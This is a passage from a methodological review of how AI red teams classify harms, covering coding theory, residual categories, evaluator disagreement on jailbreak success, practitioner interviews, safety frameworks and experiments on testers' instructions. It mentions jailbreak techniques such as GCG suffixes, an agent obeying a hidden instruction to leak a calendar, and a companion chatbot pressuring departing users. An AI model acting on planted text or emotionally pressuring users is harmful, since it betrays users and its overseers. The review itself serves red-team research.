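James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, says that high agreement suggests clear guidelines, but even clear guidelines can lead coders to put a new hazard in the wrong category. Artstein and Poesio point out that coders agree more often by chance when they have fewer categories to choose from. Two people labelling at random will match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. A team that reports raw agreement instead of kappa may therefore be tempted to improve its figure by merging a troublesome new category into an old one.

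### Forcing the data

Sociologists were debating absorption, under other names, long before anyone coded a chatbot's replies. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) says that an analyst who wants rough numbers to test a hypothesis codes all the relevant data first and then analyses it, but that an analyst who wants new categories can't be confined to coding first and analysing afterwards. On this view, a red team can reasonably apply a fixed list to compare two models, but it would be wrong to take the results as evidence that there was nothing new to find.

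Glaser later took a much harder line. In his self-published *Basics of grounded theory analysis* (1992), he attacked Strauss and Corbin for "forcing" categories on data instead of letting them "emerge". His main target was axial coding, which applies a standard set of questions to every category. He wanted researchers to start without a research question and without having read the literature on their subject, because either could contaminate their categories. If even Strauss and Corbin's very general questions force the data, a list that starts with "violent crimes" and "sex-related crimes" must force it far more.

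Kelle (2005), in *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?*, accepts that the danger is real but thinks Glaser greatly exaggerated it. His main objection is that nobody can observe anything without already having some concepts. He describes a group of junior researchers who tried to code with blank minds, as they thought the method required. They treated every word as significant, coded every marginal incident, and ended up with more material than they could handle. Kelle adds that Glaser's method itself depends on prior knowledge, since it requires long training in sociological theory and provides lists of ready-made concepts for connecting codes. Strübing, another critic of the 1992 book, finds the same inconsistency.

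Open coders work without a codebook, but they still bring their own categories, which weakens the case for open coding as a cure for absorption. A coder who labels the companion transcript "emotional pressure" has learned somewhere that guilt can be a way of controlling people. A former fraud investigator might see a sales tactic and group the transcript with the fake kettle review. Outsiders can read AILuminate's published definitions and complain that emotional pressure is missing, but it is much harder for them to examine a coder's unwritten categories and notice what the coder didn't think of.

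Kelle's answer depends on how specific the starting categories are. "Role expectations" fits almost any social situation, so it rules out very little and can hardly force the data to fit. He says the same of plain topics such as "school" or "family". More specific categories are riskier, but he still allows them. For example, "emotional labour", a concept developed to describe the work of flight attendants, is also useful for understanding people who care for the elderly.

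Red teams could start with general questions of this kind, such as who gave the instruction, who would be hurt, and what the system did that nobody asked for. Each has a clear answer in the companion transcript, and the coder can answer them without deciding whether a crime took place. But as Kelle acknowledges, a category broad enough to fit everything isn't much use for testing a claim. A company can't use "someone would be hurt" to find out whether its new model is safer than its old one. It needs specific categories for that, and has to accept the risk that they will hide a new hazard.

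Kelle recommends managing the risk by looking for cases that don't fit. His example is Donald Cressey, who suspected that embezzlers usually saw their own breach of trust as more justified than other people's crimes, and then looked for embezzlers who would prove him wrong. A red team can do this with an existing category by going through every transcript under "nonviolent crimes" and noting what the crime was. This is a better check than rereading ten transcripts to see whether the label seems reasonable, because it will seem reasonable for rough matches too. Kelle also suggests applying competing theories to the same data, which for a red team would mean coding a sample with a second taxonomy. If the transcripts in one category of the first taxonomy spread over four categories of the second, the first is probably too coarse there.

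### What "Other" can and can't catch

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classification systems in use, including the international list of causes of death and South Africa's racial categories under apartheid. They argue that each category unavoidably "valorizes some point of view and silences another". Residual categories are just as hard to avoid. One of the two counted seven on their own computer desktop, including "misc." and "misc. correspondence".

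The expectation that a classification should be complete is part of the problem. In *What Are You?*, a recollection in the book, Star describes growing up in a part of Rhode Island where children asked every newcomer about their ethnic background. Most were some mixture of Italian, French and Portuguese. When she said she was half Jewish, one child asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic. The accompanying text lists the requirements for an ideal classification, including that it cover everything in its area. Under that requirement, a botanist who finds an unknown plant names it, and a doctor who has to put something in a patient's record enters "unknown", which leaves room for a later discovery. Bowker and Star say that no working system they examined met their requirements, and they doubt that one ever could.

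In practice "unknown" seldom leads to a discovery, because people use residual categories to get things out of the way. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, compares them to a kitchen junk drawer and lists forms they take, including "don't know", "not stated", "incoherent" and "none of the above", which mean quite different things. A red team's "Other" can easily contain all of these, so a transcript in Welsh that the coder couldn't read gets the same code as a garbled log and a clear case of emotional pressure. Splitting "Other" into "can't tell what happened" and "clear problem, no category" takes almost no effort and gives the team a small set of transcripts that someone might actually read.

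Requiring a minimum number of cases for each category can also hide rare but important ones. The standard list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand gives a job its own category only if enough people do it, and puts the others under "not elsewhere classified". Star points out that under such a rule the Prime Minister is a residual case, and a few cases of bubonic plague would be too. A red team that waits for fifty examples before it adds a category is using the same kind of rule.

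Her main example, AIDS, is the best real case of absorption in this literature. Doctors knew Kaposi's sarcoma as a rare cancer, found mostly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent. In the late 1970s it began to appear in San Francisco among younger and otherwise healthy men. Each diagnosis was correct, so a table of cancers would have shown a few more cases of a known disease, but not that the patients were unusual. The equivalent for a red team is a transcript with a correct label and an unexpected victim. More careful labeling won't reveal who the victim is, so the team has to record that separately.

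A new category built from the data can also hide cases, particularly if it is named from only the first dozen. One early name for the condition was "gay-related immune deficiency". It came from the cases doctors had seen, as Glaser would have wanted, and it was wrong. People who caught the disease from blood transfusions or as health workers didn't fit it, and their cases remained unexplained for several years. Star attributes much of the delay to stigma, so the classification was only partly responsible.

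A residual category also doesn't catch cases filed under a label that is true but too broad. Statisticians use the term "garbage code" for a cause of death too vague to explain much about why the person died. *Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* reports that the major garbage codes accounted for 140,804 of about a million deaths, or 14.1 per cent. Only 5,966 of these, about 4 per cent, had the code for an unknown cause, so an auditor who checked only that code would have missed the rest. Heart failure alone accounted for 36,683. Those patients' hearts may well have failed, but the code doesn't record why, and prevention depends on the reason. "Nonviolent crimes" could easily cause the same problem in red-team data, since it covers fraud, theft, drug offences and much else, and an engineer can't tell from the category total what to fix.

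### When a hazard deserves its own category

A new attack strategy doesn't need a new harm category if the harm is the same. If a tester gets fraud advice by asking for it as a sonnet, the strategy is new but the harm is still fraud, and adding a separate harm category would split one problem in two. Many cases in which a taxonomy seems to have absorbed a new hazard into an existing category are probably like this.

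*The What and Why of Categories* defines a category as a set of things that people treat as the same for some purpose. A test that follows fairly directly from this definition, though it isn't an established standard, is whether treating the new cases like the old ones would lead to a mistake. In red-team data, the most likely mistakes are about the cause, the victim or the remedy.

| New cases | Cause | Victim | Remedy | Decision |
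|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud advice in a sonnet, compared with other fraud advice | Same: the chatbot grants a request it should refuse | Same | Largely the same | Keep under fraud, and record the sonnet as the attack strategy |
| Agent forwards a calendar because of a hidden instruction, compared with other privacy cases | Different: the agent takes a stranger's text as a command | Same: the person whose data leaks | Different: limit what text from outside can make the agent do | Subcategory of privacy |
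| Companion chatbot pleads with a departing user, compared with nonviolent crimes | Different: nobody asked for help with a crime | Different: the user, not a third party | Different: change how the chatbot responds to goodbyes | New category |

The calendar case is the hardest of these to classify. One could class the hidden instruction as another attack strategy, along with the sonnet. That works if the team records strategies as well as harms, because an engineer can then find every transcript in which an agent obeyed planted text. If the team records only harms, it needs the subcategory under privacy, or engineers will be unable to find the cases that require a different fix.

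The remedy should usually count most, since a team codes its transcripts largely to decide what to fix. A regulator might reasonably care more about the victim, and want a separate category for harm to children even where the fix is identical. The test is weakest for a new hazard, because nobody knows the remedy yet. In that case a different cause or victim is enough to create a provisional category, and one serious transcript should be enough too. The team can merge the category back later by adding up the counts, but splitting a category would require rereading every transcript in it.

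New categories interfere with comparisons over time. If the team in the model creates "emotional pressure" in the second month and files everything correctly, the count for nonviolent crimes falls from 144 to 100. Only 20 of that drop of 44 reflects a safer chatbot, and the other 24 comes from transcripts misfiled in the first month. To report the change accurately, the team has to recode the first month as well.

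## Surveys of practice: where red-teaming studies get their harm categories

Absorption matters more if many teams work from the same few lists, and most published studies seem to borrow their categories. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, 4 proposed a new one and 19 used none.

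### What the 76 papers borrowed

Wan and colleagues searched the main venues for natural language processing, human-computer interaction and machine learning in June 2025. They found 433 papers and kept the 76 that red-teamed text-based language models or agents. Two of them each coded half of the papers and then checked all the codes together, so there is no measure of how well they agreed.

They counted many kinds of source as taxonomies. The sources that the papers borrowed from include 22 datasets and benchmarks, three models or services that flag harmful text, the usage policies of four AI companies and an executive order by President Biden. One of the datasets is a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments from a 2017 competition. Only a few of the sources are lists written to classify harms, such as a later version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy.

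A company writes a usage policy to tell customers what they may not do, so it has little reason to mention hazards in which the customer does nothing wrong. An agent that deletes the wrong folder breaks no usage policy, and neither does a companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave. A red team that takes its harm categories from such a policy will probably have none that fits either case.

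A paper can also borrow its definition of harm, meaning the rule for deciding whether a reply is harmful at all. Only 5 of the 76 developed their own. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work and 18 left the decision to an existing model. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

Wan and colleagues recorded which harms each paper set out to attack, so the 53 is not a count of studies that coded their transcripts deductively. A study that starts with prompts already sorted into categories may never sort its transcripts and instead treat the prompt's category as the category of the failure, as AILuminate does. The 19 papers without a taxonomy did not necessarily use open coding either, since some may have reported only how often their attacks worked.

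About 70 per cent of the papers reused a taxonomy, which may also be too high an estimate for the field. The search required one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline" as well as "red teaming", which probably favoured papers that had a taxonomy to discuss. It left out preprints and company reports.

None of these counts measures how many hazards the 53 papers missed. A paper that borrowed a good list may have missed none. To check, someone would have to reread its transcripts without the list, which isn't possible in a survey of published papers.

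### Eight evaluators and one set of replies

Software often decides whether an attack succeeded. Of the 76 papers, 39 used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into set categories, and 35 instructed a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Fourteen searched the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and only 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined these methods.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by having eight evaluators judge the same replies. To generate the replies, they sent all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, to two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used two attacks on each model. GCG appends a computer-generated string of characters to the request, and the other attack alters the model internally to stop it refusing. This produced 2,080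 replies.

The first author then labeled the 1,040 replies to the GCG attack without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, and counted 48 as successful attacks. The table compares the evaluators' verdicts with her labels. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that the evaluator counted as successful.

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Kappa | Successes missed | False alarms |
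|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge with a rating scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge answering yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
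| Judge with a rating scale and criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge answering yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest success rates, 1.9 and 7.7 per cent, come from the same Llama-3 replies. OpenAI Moderation, a service that flags harmful text, has the lowest kappa, even though it gave the same verdict as the annotator on 92 per cent of the replies. Agreement can be this high while kappa is low because so few attacks succeeded.

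A study that used only one evaluator could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the models. Llama-3 appeared clearly more vulnerable than the other model under OpenAI Moderation and less vulnerable under the HarmBench classifier, though the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the two.

OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were replies to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news. A reply absorbed into the wrong harm category still counts as a failure, but the service counted these replies as harmless. If a team used it to choose which transcripts to read, even careful open coding afterwards couldn't recover the missed replies.

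The missing category probably explains some of the 23 misses, but it isn't possible to say how many. At least 23 of the 48 successes involved misinformation, so an evaluator that missed 35 of the 48 at random would have missed about 17 of those 23 anyway. The HarmBench classifier doesn't need a misinformation category, because it checks whether the reply is a clear instance of what the user asked for. It still missed 16 successes on Llama-3, 14 of which were replies to misinformation requests, so fake news may simply be hard to judge.

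In another case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody. A tally by type of harm would have counted the story as violence under the first two evaluators and left it out under the other two. None of the four would have recorded it as misinformation.

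This is the experiment's closest example of absorption, but it is weak evidence because it is only one reply. The annotator's rules also excluded obvious jokes, so the violence flags look more like false alarms than a real hazard placed in the wrong category. The case does show that an evaluator can give a reply a definite but wrong label instead of leaving it unlabeled.

Under the annotator's rules, misfiling a request can also change how strictly the reply is judged. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a success if it agreed and gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm. A reply about a new hazard would therefore count as a success more readily if a coder filed the hazard under "weapons" rather than "fake news".

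Wan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. One person produced the reference labels, and she couldn't always check the facts in a reply, such as claims about the history of an unfamiliar country. All the requests were in English and came from one dataset. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. They also ran Llama Guard 3 without the list of hazard categories in its official prompt, which may have changed its results. These choices affect the individual figures much more than the finding that evaluators disagree about identical replies.

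### How practitioners come to use a list

Papers rarely explain why they use one set of harm categories rather than another. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 22 people who worked with red-team datasets about this choice. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews mostly describe academic work. The study shares its two lead authors with the review of 76 papers, so it isn't an entirely independent check on that review.

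Several interviewees got their categories along with their data. Two took harmful instructions from AdvBench. Another used BeaverTails, a set of questions, and adopted its 14 harm categories. One of the AdvBench users selected mostly illegal activities because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. That is a reasonable judgement, but someone who reused his dataset would find little fake news in it and might not know why.

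Red-teaming studies also get harm categories from software. One interviewee used OpenAI Moderation to find adversarial prompts in a set of conversations, then kept those whose replies Llama Guard classed as harmful. Another took his definition of toxicity from a classifier for offensive dialogue. If a filter has no category for a hazard, the filtered dataset will probably contain few examples of it, and researchers who take their categories from that dataset will have no sign that anything is missing.

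Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees rarely challenged the definitions they had inherited. One interviewee did remove 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own classifier, because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them. But he was correcting an existing category, and it is harder to notice that a category is missing.

The borrowed lists also affected what people meant by a diverse dataset. One interviewee considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published risk taxonomy. By that standard, adding a hazard from outside the taxonomy would not make a dataset more diverse.

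Even within categories, the variety can be superficial. The BeaverTails user said most of its 100 or more harmful actions were rewordings of one another, and an AdvBench user made a similar complaint. Interviewees who collected real conversations instead sought diversity in people, tasks and ways of getting around safeguards. One of them, who ran public competitions, said no dataset could ever be fully representative because new attacks and risks keep appearing.

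Two of these interviewees' projects, taken together, come closest to a comparison of deductive and open coding. One interviewee ran sessions in which people tested models in Spanish and Basque, and set 22 categories before the sessions began. The other collected forum posts in which users of a humanlike chatbot discussed how to "tame" it, then grouped what he found into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues see this contrast as the familiar trade-off between keeping to a study's goals and catching unexpected harms.

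Comparing the two projects can't test that trade-off, because they covered different chatbots, users and languages, and nobody coded either dataset with the other's method. The 22 preset categories might have covered everything in the forum posts or only half of it.

Some hazards never reach the coding stage. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single exchanges, so a chatbot that wears down a user's wish to leave over twenty messages would not appear in their data, whatever categories the coder used. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. A psychologist or a youth worker might have suggested different things to test, though the interviews can't confirm this.

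### Company red teams and safety frameworks

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, many of them at technology firms. One worked at a large social media platform on a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four members of his team monitored a different set of assigned keywords. He said that when they met to coordinate, they discussed only those keywords.

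A keyword list is even more restrictive than a harm taxonomy. A harmful comment that contains none of the keywords may never reach the team, while someone with a broad category such as "nonviolent crimes" will at least read unusual cases that roughly fit it. This is one person's account of one team, so most companies may not work this way. But few of the other interviewees used research on users to decide what counts as harm either. When Ren and colleagues asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, the answers included teenagers, people who easily believe others, and "only consumers" of the company's shopping site.

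If a red team finds something new, the company needs a way to add it to the list of risks it manages. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. These frameworks explain how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. One criterion is whether the company promises that new risks found through red teaming or other evaluations will lead it to revise its risk models, which are its accounts of how a danger could turn into harm.

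Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0 per cent on that criterion. NVIDIA scored 10 per cent, which on this scale means its framework barely mentions the idea. The scores for having a process to look for unknown risks before release were almost as low. Amazon got 10 per cent, G42 and NVIDIA got 7, and the other nine got 0. The companies did better at covering risks already described in the literature, with scores of up to 75 per cent for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

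OpenAI made a stronger promise in an early version of its framework, which included a team effort to identify and add new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing list was almost certainly incomplete. Meta's framework scored 75 per cent, one of the few higher scores in this area, for having a way to deal with new risks discovered after release.

These scores measure what companies have promised in public, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Most of the frameworks track only two to four kinds of catastrophic risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company could add "emotional pressure" to its everyday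 red-team codebook without changing its framework. The zeros therefore show that outsiders have no commitment to hold these companies to, not that red-team findings go unused.

### Why teams reuse lists

The strongest reason to reuse an existing list of harm categories is that it lets researchers compare their results with those of other studies. One interviewee in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study chose a dataset that earlier papers in his field had used so that he could compare his method fairly with theirs.

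But a shared list doesn't make results comparable unless the judging is the same too. In the experiment with eight evaluators, the success rate on Llama-3 varied by a factor of four even though the requests, models and replies were identical. The cutoff score for counting a reply as harmful matters as well. With one of the evaluators, the success rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted, and 1.3 per cent when only scores of 5 did. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another benchmark, each specify a single evaluator for this reason. A team that borrows categories for comparison should therefore borrow the evaluator and the cutoff as well, and say so. It can still code the same transcripts again with its own categories, since that doesn't change the comparable figures.

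Legal duties also favour fixed lists. The interviewee with 22 preset categories was working on whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and showing that a model meets named requirements takes results for each one. Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules for the companies' frameworks. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. A California law requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each time they violate their own.

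Rules like these could discourage open-ended promises. A company can prove fairly easily that it tested for five named hazards, but much less easily that it searched properly for unknown ones, and a vague promise might expose it to a fine. This may partly explain the low scores on unknown risks, although Stelling and colleagues did not test it. The law is less of an excuse for leaving new hazards out of internal codebooks, because a team can report on every required category and still keep others.

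The third reason is that creating a dataset from scratch takes more time and money than downloading one. Two interviewees said that they had few datasets to choose from when they started. Sorting the results is also expensive. The interviewee who ran competitions had more than 2 million chats from one of them and considered it infeasible even to hire people to read them all. For comparison, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues built their own codebook from 22 interviews, with 47 detailed codes under 21 broader ones.

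A team with millions of chats has to let software do most of the sorting, and software is much easier to check against a fixed list than against categories that are still changing. People can still open-code a random sample, but it has to come from the whole corpus, including the chats the software marked as harmless.

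## Controlled experiments on fixed lists and instructions

A survey can show how many teams borrow a list of harms, but measuring how the list changes their results takes an experiment in which only the list or the instruction varies. Two of the most useful experiments of this kind are more than forty years old and don't involve AI. One is about cars that won't start, and the other is about what people want from a job.

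### Leaving causes off a list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "All other problems". Two other groups saw a version with three of the six named branches removed. Every group's instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch causes.

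Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "All other problems", but few moved nearly enough. A later chapter by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gives the figures and also covers professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", if fully adjusted | "All other", as estimated | Share of the missing causes moved to "All other" |
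|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the chapter's figures. In the first row, for example, the missing branches accounted for 39 points, and "All other" gained 6.2. The remaining points went to the branches still on the page, so the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent.

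Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share and the students who saw the same tree moved 16 per cent. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the true difference could easily be smaller or larger. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

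In a second fault-tree study, people who saw a shortened tree judged that cars fail to start less often overall. A short list of harms might likewise make a system look safer to readers before anyone has counted any cases. In the fault-tree work, dividing one branch into two also made people attribute about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of problems, while the amount of detail under a branch made little difference. If this holds for harm taxonomies, adding "emotional pressure" to the list would have much more effect than writing a long definition of it.

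The students estimated frequencies from memory, so they could fail to think of a cause that wasn't on the page. A coder has the transcript in front of her and only has to decide which category it belongs in. The experiment more closely matches the task of reviewing a draft codebook for anything missing.

How well the result applies to coders also depends on why people under-adjust. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested roughly three explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), stretch the remaining branches to include them (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Failing to think of a cause should be the smallest problem for coders. Stretching a branch is very close to coding a plea to stay as "nonviolent crimes". A coder may well trust a list from an industry consortium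 more than one a colleague wrote last week.

In the earlier model of absorption, the invented coders put a fifth of the unlisted cases under "Other". The students' estimates of 16 and 28 per cent fall on either side of that figure. This supports the model only weakly, because the students estimated shares and did not file cases themselves.

### Asking with and without a list

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to give people a list of answers (a closed question) or let them answer in their own words (an open question). *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes 1979 experiments by Schuman and Stanley Presser that asked comparable groups what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from five options on a card, while the other answered freely and the researchers sorted the answers afterwards.

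| What people prefer in a job | With the card | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
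| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60 per cent of the free answers fit none of the five options on the card, compared with only 1 per cent of the answers given with the card. People who would have said "nice conditions" without the card evidently picked one of its options instead of objecting to them.

Because the first card may have been a bad one, Schuman and Presser wrote another, using the categories they had built from the free answers, and ran the experiment twice more. The new card still covered only 58 per cent of the free answers. A red team that builds its codebook from one month's transcripts can probably expect a similar gap in coverage the next month, though harms may well vary less than what people say about work.

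The card also changed how men and women compared. With the card, men were more likely than women to choose income and advancement, but the free answers showed no such difference. Similarly, a red team might find that two models fail in different ways under one codebook but not under another.

These results don't prove that the free answers were better, because some of the new categories look like vaguer versions of an old one. If "satisfaction" and "enjoyable work" both belong with "feeling of accomplishment", the free answers give that group 53.7 per cent, close to the card's 59.1. The card may have made people answer more precisely. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a properly constructed closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. Open coders can be vague in the same way. One who writes "bad advice" beside forty transcripts has recorded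 less than a deductive coder who had to choose between medical and legal advice.

The comparison with coders is weaker here than it is for the fault tree. A person asked about jobs may have no settled preference until she sees the card, so the card can change the preference it is meant to measure, whereas a coder's list doesn't change the transcript. Coders also get training and can object to their list, while the respondents saw theirs only once.

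One lesson that transfers easily from the experiments is to print the escape option on the form. Schuman and Presser asked people about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30 per cent gave an opinion anyway. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, this fell to 10 per cent or less. Other experiments in the review found that offering a middle position raised the number of people who took it by between 10 and 49 per cent. If a codebook tells coders to raise problem cases with the supervisor but the form has no "Other", the supervisor will probably hear about few of them. The fault-tree result suggests that coders will use even a printed "Other" less often than they should.

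### Changing the instructions to the attacker

Lists can affect red-team data before anyone codes it, through the instructions given to testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied these instructions in two stages. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the material, labelled what they found and merged the labels into thirteen ways in which instructions differ, which is a form of open coding. They also used a commercial AI research tool for extra ideas, and say it may have influenced which differences they noticed.

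The instructions for red-teaming exercises varied widely. In one exercise, they were to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories. They ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some didn't define what counted as harmful, while others gave criteria for each category of harm. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The review covers only what organisations have published, and some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

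For the second stage, Feffer and colleagues took five real instruction texts written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a language model to rewrite each text to ask for one of three kinds of harm (autonomy, physical or psychological) at one of three levels of detail, which they call risk granularity. For physical harm, the low-level wording was "physical harm", the medium-level wording was "loss of life harm", and the high-level wording added an emphasis on instructions for making ricin, a poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions, one for each combination of text, harm and level.

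The same language model then followed each set to produce 100 attacks against each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. The attack method and settings also stayed the same throughout. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. Some replies failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
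|---|---|
| Risk granularity: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, with length the strongest and definitions of harm the weakest (p = 0.042). The researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, once as the attacker and once as a target, and reported the same main patterns.

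The result for granularity needs to be separated by type of harm, because the three types behave differently.

| Harm named | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm. The most detailed instructions did best only for psychological harm, and they account for the whole recovery at the high level in the combined figures. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger makes a model refuse. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time, against 5.3 per cent for those that named ricin. Each type of harm had only one example at the high level, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from detail and how much from the choice of ricin.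 Another poison, or a car accident, might have given different results.

The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because they measured these properties in the rewritten texts rather than assigning them. Whether a text had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, and the overall rates imply that about two of the five had each. The comparison between instructions with and without definitions is therefore between roughly two texts and three, which may differ in many other ways. Collecting thousands of attacks per text doesn't separate the effect of definitions from those other differences, so this result doesn't show that red teams should keep their harm definitions from testers.

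The effects are also modest. The four properties together explain about 6 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the target model, the type of harm and the original text raises this to about 10 per cent. The researchers estimate that a typical change of target model shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the type of harm named shifts them by a factor of 1.24. They take this to mean that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The estimates are also consistent with the simpler explanation that some harms are easier to elicit than others.

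The experiment has a more basic limit as a comparison between fixed lists and open coding, because it measured how often attacks worked, and an instruction can raise that figure without revealing anything new. An instruction that produces a hundred versions of the same successful trick has a success rate of 100 per cent but reveals only one hazard, while one that succeeds only ten times might reveal ten. Feffer and colleagues write that the coverage of risks is more a design decision than a discovery. This is very plausible, but they argue for it from success rates and didn't count the kinds of failure found under each instruction.

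The attackers were also language models, which tend to follow the instructions in their prompts. A person told to look for physical harm may get bored and try something else, or notice in passing that the chatbot gives sulky replies when she says goodbye. The researchers say that simulations can't replace studies with human testers and that they hope to prompt such studies.

### Hazards that nobody tried to find

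If a company gives its testers AILuminate's twelve categories and asks each of them to cover two, no tester has a reason to say goodbye to a companion chatbot and check whether it responds with emotional pressure. Even excellent open coders who then read every transcript without a list can't find that pressure, because the transcripts don't contain it. Open coding can recover harms that a codebook would have hidden, but only if the testers' instructions didn't keep them out of the transcripts.

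Steering doesn't completely exclude new hazards, since a system can fail in ways the tester didn't ask for. A tester working on self-harm might accidentally trigger a plea from the system by ending a long conversation. An open coder would have a good chance of noticing the plea, unlike a coder who only checks the reply against the self-harm rules. But such accidents are likely to be few, and they will cluster around whatever the testers were told to do.

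There is nevertheless a respectable case for steering testers on purpose. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, argue that testers with open-ended instructions drift towards attacks that are familiar or easy. Simply paying for more attacks may then buy more of the same. In their method, a program writes a separate instruction for each attempt by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

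- the rule the tester should get the model to break, from a company's content safety policy
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chooses freely but must settle before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

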